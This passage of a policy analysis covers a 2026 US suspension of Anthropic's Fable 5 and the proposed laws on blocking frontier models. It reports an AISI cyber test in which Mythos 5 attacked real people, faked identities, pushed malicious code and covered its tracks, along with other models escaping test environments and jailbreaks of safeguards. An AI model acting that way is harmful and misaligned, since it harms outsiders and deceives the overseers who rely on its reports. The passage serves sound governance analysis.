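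CAISI also faces pressure from its own government. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The newspaper relied on several people familiar with the matter, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and some officials thought the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

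Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let publication continue as far as possible. He accepted that the NSA should deal with serious national security weaknesses, but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The halt does not seem to have been complete. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal*'s story, and the November draft on uplift is public. Yet the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that the instruction mainly affected findings about American models, which outsiders would need to check a decision like the one of 12 June.

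Testers have good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a list of a model's best hacking skills could too. But testers could still publish how many attempts they made, how long they worked, which version of the model they had and how severe the worst finding was. Anthropic published much of that about Fable 5 without revealing the techniques.

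Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could soften the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it influence and money. CAISI already had a mixed role. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for it in March included spreading AI through the American economy and supporting adoption of American AI abroad. An organisation with those aims may find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is unsafe.

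Giving the decision to the NSA doesn't solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

### When the test causes the harm

AISI learned in July that a capability test can be dangerous. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two simulated networks over 122 runs with seven models. In each run, a model attempted a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that the models had the resources a human attacker would have.

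In ten of the runs, models went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

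On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The test set-up was partly to blame for the models' misbehaviour. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. The models also had no instructions to stay away from real people. AISI doesn't think these flaws explain everything, because some models misbehaved even with correct instructions.

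The incident also shows that a small sample can easily miss misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run out of 35. If that was its true rate, a tester who did only 20 runs would have had a better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs were also not all independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

Experts disagree about how badly AISI behaved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agrees that purpose-built monitoring should have been on from the start. They largely agree that internet access can be justified in future tests, but only with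 monitoring.

Other organizations had incidents like AISI's. Nolan reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access during a test, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar breaches that summer. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in an outside tester's sealed environment to read files beyond it. The company rated the incident as minor.

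AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and checking beforehand that each task has a legitimate solution. It has also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This work takes staff time, which makes a 30-day window harder to meet. Testers who skip these safeguards to meet a launch date risk causing the kind of attack they are trying to prevent.

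The results are also hard to interpret. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they recognise a test. More runs of the same test would not distinguish between these explanations.

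### Releasing early or testing longer

One argument for a quick, staged release is that laboratory testing can miss flaws. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within three days of Fable 5's launch, even though the model had already undergone more than 1,000 hours of testing. A developer can give a model to a few vetted organisations first, then widen access gradually while watching for misuse. If a classifier fails, Anthropic still has its other layers of protection. Delay also prevents defenders from using the model to repair flaws, and Anthropic expected rivals to reach the same level within a year.

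However, the value of monitoring depends on how well people respond to it. In an experiment of 122 runs, AISI took three days to notice a model attacking strangers from its own machines. A company has to find a few dangerous users among millions of ordinary ones. The plan fails altogether for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or recall them.

One argument for longer validation is that AISI was still making progress on Fable 5 when its time ran out. It had a single-turn jailbreak within hours and multi-step attacks after two days, so another two weeks might well have produced something more serious. Extra time would also let a second team repeat the important tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors for the government's process and acknowledges that they would add time and expense, which it considers manageable.

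A long test of a finished model can be out of date by the time it ends, and it achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. A fixed testing period for every release also makes little sense. A model with clearly new hacking abilities deserves far more time than a small update, which might need only a rerun of saved attacks and a check of the changed parts.

Starting tests earlier would remove much of the conflict between speed and care. In 2025 the two institutes worked on prototypes of the safeguards months before people used them, so they already understood the system when the final version arrived. The August framework reportedly asks for models as close to launch as possible, which suits a final check but leaves too little time if testing starts then. Officials could also ask for early versions, use them to develop attacks and build safe test environments, and then briefly examine the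 exact product. This would require developers to hand over unfinished models voluntarily, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests that officials cannot count on that.

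## Whether withdrawing one model reduces risk

Even when the government has clear legal power and the weakness is confirmed, taking a model offline makes people safer only if attackers lose more from it than defenders do. In June, the order ended up cutting off everyone's access to both Anthropic models.

### How a withdrawal could buy time

Taking a model offline prevents it from helping anyone write a new exploit. It also gives the developer time to repair the safeguards and software maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers find them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the term "preparation time" for a similar window, the months in which defenders can work with the best closed models before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

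Project Glasswing is the best example of the idea in practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders a head start. They work for Anthropic, so they are defending their employer's decision. They also write that the head start, which lasted less than five months, is over. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

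Glasswing helped defenders because they had a tool that attackers lacked. Withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers, unless officials exempt the defenders. Withdrawing Fable 5 also does little to slow the developers of open-weight models, who keep catching up. A withdrawal reduces risk only if the model is well ahead of the alternatives, attackers have few substitutes for it, and defenders keep their access.

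### How far ahead the models were

Z.ai released an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, within days of the June order. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI (2026) also rated its cyber skills equal to those of Opus 4.6, which was far weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic's strongest models were therefore clearly ahead of anything an attacker could download in June.

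In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Two later estimates appear inconsistent. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 was six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, about three months.

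Much of the difference between the estimates arises because Raschka used an index of general ability, while Epoch AI used its own index, which consists mostly of exploit-building tests. Mythos Preview's jump on Epoch AI's index had left open models further behind. The estimates also cover different models, because Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November, after Lee and Barry's article appeared.

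The counting method also affects the measured lag. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score, so the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score hadn't changed.

The estimated gap can also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

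The cyber figure is more relevant to a decision about hacking risk, and it suggests a lead of about six to seven months. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been somewhat weaker than Anthropic's comparison implies.

Raschka's figures still help estimate how long a withdrawal could matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored higher overall than Fable 5 within 148 days of Fable 5's launch. Even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have kept that level of general ability out of open release for less than five months.

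### What attackers could use instead

The most obvious substitute in June was another American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online. AISI names it and Mythos Preview as the two models behind some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had observed. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 also matched Amazon's results without needing a jailbreak.

GLM-5.2 was a better substitute for some tasks than for others. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a claim that it matched Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding. These results are consistent with AISI's lower estimate, which also covered exploits and long attacks.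 But most of what Amazon's jailbreak produced was a list of flaws, and finding flaws is the task for which attackers had the best alternatives.

Withdrawing a monitored model could push some malicious users towards a downloaded one. Some attackers would choose a downloaded model even if it was weaker, because no developer could monitor them, keep records of their use or close their accounts. Open models also refuse less. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times. They estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek model. A criminal can afford many failed attempts at the DeepSeek price.

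Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that open models had made it pointless to worry about who could use Mythos. He was largely right about finding flaws, but probably a month or two early about whole attacks. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, completed AISI's 32-step simulated network takeover in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten in the spring. The Kimi K3 result suggests that Mythos's lead over open models in long attacks was shrinking within weeks of the order, though neither model's result proves that it could break into a well-defended company.

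The June suspension could therefore plausibly have helped only if the jailbreak could unlock Fable 5's most advanced exploit-building abilities, and nobody has published evidence that it could.

### Safety choices outside American control

How long a lead lasts depends partly on decisions by Beijing companies such as Moonshot. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to reduce the model's hacking ability, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

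On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, so the cuts took Kimi from above an existing open rival to below it, which fits the stated aim. The released version can still do harm, and it is a much better hacking tool than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%. People with the weights can also train the model further to try to restore what Moonshot left out.

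Z.ai took a weaker step in August, delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. By Anthropic's account, Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models.

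In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA, which cites Reuters. Such rules could do more to preserve a gap in hacking ability than another order against Anthropic, but American officials don't control whether China adopts or enforces them.

### What defenders lost

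The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and the foreign partners for longer. Any government agencies that already had the model also lost access, at a time when officials said they were hardening the government's own systems. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models partway through evaluating them.

Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive work this prevented, but a rough estimate is possible. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the 56 days to 2 June, or about 180 a day. At that rate, two weeks without a comparable model would delay the discovery of about 2,500 flaws. The true number was probably much lower, because partners could still use other models and some of the flaws would have been easy to find anyway.

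Finding flaws faster helps only if people can repair them, so a short pause in discovery might do little damage if maintainers already have months of reports to work through. But each published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned repairs that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user could be attacked just by loading a web page.

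This makes time more valuable to defenders, who need it to deliver updates as well as write them. A suspension of a few weeks could help if known repairs were about to reach users. But if repairs are public for weeks before users get them, attackers can use an open model to exploit the flaws they reveal while the closed model is offline.

The government could have kept more of the benefit by withdrawing only Fable 5 and leaving Mythos 5 with vetted defenders. That would not have addressed officials' reported concern about a partner with Chinese links, but they could have removed only that partner. The 26 June exemption shows that selective access was possible, though it took officials two weeks to arrange.

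### Costs to customers and allies

Customers everywhere lost Fable 5 from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. The loss of access is well documented, but the harm it caused is not. Legion LegalTech's claim of "existential" harm is an allegation in a lawsuit. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) argued on 15 June that the immediate economic damage in Europe would be limited, because the models were only days old and probably no company had built its whole business around them. That was an early opinion, but a sensible one. Customers could also fall back on Opus 4.8, so they lost only Fable 5's advantages over that model.

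Suspending the model after six months would cost more, because companies would have built products around it by then. The low cost of the June suspension is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a later order.

The political reaction came quickly. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes calls for more European control over AI from politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports similar alarm in Britain and Canada. Britain and the European Union asked for exemptions, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, and European officials discussed a trusted-partner scheme with Washington but got no commitment.

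These reactions are evidence of lost trust, but building a European model is much harder than calling for one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. It describes Chinese models as an alternative that American export controls cannot restrict.

Some of the evidence for a shift to other models is weaker than it looks. Lawfare presents GLM-5.2 as a market response to the order, because Z.ai released it the day after the order (CAISI gives the release date as 16 June) and advertised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on one from Alibaba. Training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so the order could have influenced how Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 but not its decision to develop it.

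GLM-5.2 did become one of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400. But Chinese models were already attracting American customers with low prices, and GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals. Linking a lasting shift to the suspension would require evidence that customers who lost Fable 5 moved to Chinese or European models and stayed there after 1 July. No such evidence seems to have appeared, so a lasting shift is still a prediction.

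### Export controls after publication

Commerce could pressure Anthropic because the company controls the servers its models run on. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where the government can still stop something that a developer or user needs.

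Once weights are published, people can copy them from one another without dealing with the original developer. An American order can't make a user in Brazil delete a file, and a release by a Chinese company may never pass through the United States. If weights count as software, the regulations' exemption for widely available software might cover them. Just Security expects controls on open models to be porous and to disrupt innovation, and notes that the Biden administration's rule on model weights covered only closed models.

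The government has its clearest opportunity for control before an American company publishes a model's weights. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo. By Raschka's calculation, Ergo scored at a level that Fable 5 had reached at its launch on 9 June. Amazon, whose researchers found the June jailbreak, has thus published a model with about the same general ability as the one the government withdrew. Ergo may be much less dangerous, because general ability is not the same as hacking ability. Officials could have tested it before release but can't recall it now. Their August framework reportedly exempts open models from review.

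Export controls can still restrict foreign developers mainly by limiting access to what they need to build a model, especially advanced chips. Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the controls did not keep those chips from one of the developers they were meant to slow.

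Access to closed models may be another. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, American companies could slow open competitors by detecting and blocking bulk queries.

Washington can also restrict dealings with particular companies by putting them on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) expected Washington to add some Chinese AI companies. Listing them could make their next models harder to train, but would not remove earlier models from anyone's computer.

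### What would show that a suspension prevented harm

An absence of attacks after 12 June is weak evidence that the withdrawal reduced risk, because Anthropic had seen no harmful result from a jailbreak before the order either. Comparing incident counts before and after would not help much, because eighteen days is a short period and the number of reported flaws was already rising quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a later surge of serious disclosures that people called "Black October". Even that surge may have come from defenders finding more flaws, many of which may never have led to an attack.

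Tracing individual attackers would provide better evidence. Investigators could look for accounts that were using Fable 5 against real targets when it went offline, then try to establish whether the same people completed their attacks with GPT-5.5 or an open model. The suspension hindered them if they gave up or needed several more weeks, but not if they switched tools the same evening.

Repairs made during those 18 days could also have reduced the risk. Suppose Fable 5 could find a flaw that no other available model could, a maintainer fixed it on 20 June, and attackers tried to exploit it in July. The suspension would probably have prevented that attack. An assessment would also have to count any attack that succeeded because a Glasswing partner, without Mythos 5, didn't find the flaw in time.

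The most useful records are Anthropic's logs, which could show what people asked Fable 5 to do between 9 and 12 June. But Anthropic normally keeps that traffic for only 30 days, so the logs were probably deleted by the middle of July unless the company or the government preserved them for an investigation.

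## What a statute would change

No law required Lutnick to put his evidence in writing before he suspended Fable 5, or to show it to anyone afterwards. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since drafted laws that would. They disagree about whether a judge should review the evidence before or after officials act, and about how much danger justifies a block.

### The proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first of these proposals, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 4 June, five days before Fable 5 came out. It was a discussion draft, a text sent out for comment before formal introduction. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had persuaded her to support it.

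On 23 July Obernolte, with Trahan's support, introduced a narrower successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In late June, one of that bill's sponsors had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

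Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The company had been showing it privately to a few congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the policy framework Anthropic had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The table compares the three texts that contain a power to block. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

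| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Built with over $100 million of computing, by a company earning at least $500 million a year from the system | In the June framework, over 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Who tests | Private organisations licensed by Commerce | No routine testing | Private evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves |
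| Ground for a block | A present or impending risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | A foreseeable, imminent risk, with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
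| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No clause on state safety laws | Overrides much the same rules, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The figures for the June framework come from Quartz (2026). The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would cover more models. The difference in coverage could grow as developers learn to train strong models with less computing, because the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

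An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further than any of these. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Nobody could deploy a model above 10²⁶ operations without complying with the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. This is much closer to how drugs are approved than anything in the table.

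### The June order under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have let Lutnick act as quickly as he did in June. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, based on a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when the developer received it. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time, which he would have to explain in writing. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so 90 minutes might be enough.

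Lutnick would still have needed to point to a large enough danger. A list of minor flaws and one simple exploit are very unlikely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. He could have argued that the same technique might also unlock the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders, since nobody had ruled that out by 12 June. That might have been enough for a preliminary judgement, but it would have been a weak basis for anything longer-lasting.

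Anthropic would have replied that GPT-5.5 gave the same help. Under the bill, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which seems to favour that defence. But a separate clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Commerce could argue that an old security bulletin describing the flaw would help Anthropic's case, but the same information from a rival's chatbot would not. That reading would also stop developers with equally weak safeguards from citing one another's models as a defence.

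The bill's deadlines would have changed less than one might expect. Suppose Lutnick had served a provisional order on 12 June:

- He would have had to send a copy, with his preliminary reasons, to four congressional committees by 15 June.
- Anthropic could have applied for a hearing by 22 June. Commerce would have had 30 days from the application to hold it and decide, with the burden of showing "adequate evidence".
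- Anthropic could also have applied for the order to be lifted, and Lutnick would have had 14 days to answer.
- The order would have lapsed by 27 July at the latest, 45 days after service.

Under the FRONTIER Act, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one, except for claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The real controls ended on 30 June, so the whole suspension could have happened under the Act without a judge ever considering whether the jailbreak was dangerous. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings. The federal district court in Washington could set a final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. That is still better for a company than export-control law, which exempts Commerce's decisions from this kind of review.

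Anthropic would have gained most from what the bill requires an order to contain. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the suspension and identify any fix that would remove the risk. In June, Anthropic spent days negotiating over what officials wanted. The bill also lets the Secretary restrict particular users or forms of access, so he could have suspended Fable 5 for the public and let the Glasswing partners keep Mythos 5, without having to sort customers by nationality.

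### Could officials go back to export controls?

The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the executive branch, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause covers actions that have the effect of "conditioning" a release, so it might reach the kind of request that limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI would have had to be willing to sue, though, which seems doubtful.

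But the clause applies only when officials rely wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and did not mention the jailbreak. A future secretary could write the same letter and claim that the bill did not apply. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the real reason was the one officials gave on the phone. Officials with weak evidence would also have an incentive to claim a smaller danger, which would leave them free to use other laws.

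Anthropic's draft would leave the government's power to impose export controls in place. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft's blocking power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". His full response appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lutnick could therefore have sent the same letter on 12 June even if the draft had been law. This is surprising, since Anthropic received the letter, and it suggests that the company either thought Congress would not give up the export power or did not want to ask the administration to.

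### A judge first, or an incident first

Under the blocking power in Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to ask a federal court to stop Fable 5. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

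Courts can move quickly. Cimino compared the procedure to existing law on urgent workplace dangers, under which, as Mowshowitz notes, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer first. A judge might have heard Commerce on the evening of 12 June or over the weekend. But Commerce would have had to use Amazon's report and a day of analysis to show an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion. The judge would very probably have refused, and would have been right to, based on the evidence published since.

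Officials could not have acted against Fable 5 under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to determine that a "covered incident has occurred", so a predicted danger is not enough. Covered incidents are mostly cases of a model acting against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor. Amazon's researchers instead got Fable 5 to answer requests it should have refused. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

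That exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But it could exempt some of the most serious incidents of 2026. In the week Obernolte and Lieu introduced their bills, news emerged that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people came a few days later. A lawyer could argue that red-teaming has to take place "in a controlled environment", so the exclusion ends once a model escapes. But the words "other structured testing" suggest that the exclusion would still apply, and the bill would be better if it settled this.

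If a covered incident occurred, the company could get to a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the bill sets no expiry date for it. The department would have to report to Congress on the incident, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

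### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would not have authorized blocking a model. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which it defines with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company that described its safeguards honestly and followed its own plan could comply even if the safeguards were poor.

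New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

The European Union has a blocking power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies from 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used it in June.

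If the June events happened again, the Commission would probably move more slowly than Lutnick did. It can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for anything. It can require specific fixes only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. The article does not require this for a recall, but the Commission would have to show that the recall was "necessary and appropriate", which would be hard for a jailbreak that gave attackers so little. A recall would also cover only the European market, so the model would stay online everywhere else.

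Neither these laws nor the FRONTIER Act would clearly have required Anthropic to tell anyone about Amazon's finding. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but that term covers stolen model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and a model that deceives its developer, not a jailbreak found by a friendly researcher. Officials could easily have to rely on a chance phone call again to learn of a jailbreak. Anthropic's 30 June promise to report significant jailbreaks is more useful here than the bills, but it binds only one company.

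### Who would do the testing

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without approval from a government official or outside tester, but would have to publish a report on its own risk assessments by the day of release. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether those plans are good enough.

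The verifier reports at least every six months. At the pace of Google's autumn releases, about 11 new models could come out between two reports. The verifier must also file an extra report within seven days if it concludes that new abilities invalidate its earlier findings, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. These reports would give officials useful evidence that they did not have in June. But they probably would not start until well over a year after the law passed, because Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers get another year once the first suitable verifier has a licence.

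The verifier's main question is also hard to answer. The bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private company would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers, and the bill leaves it to Commerce to approve their methods.

Developers choose and pay their evaluators, which raises the danger of capture. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence or have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but evaluators would still want their contracts renewed. Anthropic's June framework mentioned "evaluator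 licensing" as a proper federal function, so the draft seems to retreat from that position. Cimino has since said the company wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. Commerce has to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier loses its independence from the industry, or if it approved models that turn out not to have been safe enough and gave no warning of the problem. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". The argument for this protection is that few organisations would take the job if one mistake could bankrupt them. That is probably true, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as almost the only check on careless verifiers.

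Because of the FRONTIER Act's spending limits, a start-up would not have to hire a verifier, which answers much of the free-market critics' objection about small companies. The start-up could still receive an emergency order if its model crossed the computing threshold.

Government testers would avoid the problem of payment, but they might not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI tests before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test on time. On its present budget, CAISI would miss many deadlines.

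### Weak thresholds and slow courts

Safety advocates object that a limit of 50 people or $1 billion is too high. It is harder to reach for cybercrime than it appears, because the FRONTIER Act requires the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to break into 100 hospitals and did $20 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion, but no attack would reach the limit unless a court treated them as one incident. The Kill Switch Act has lower limits, but officials could act only after the deaths or losses had occurred.

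Cimino replied that Anthropic took its figures from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has followed these bills closely, sees the figures as an old compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face have changed what is politically possible.

A lower limit would make mistaken suspensions easier, so it is more defensible if the first order is short. A $100 million limit with a seven-day provisional order might do less harm to developers than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion limit with a 45-day order, but none of the three texts contains that combination.

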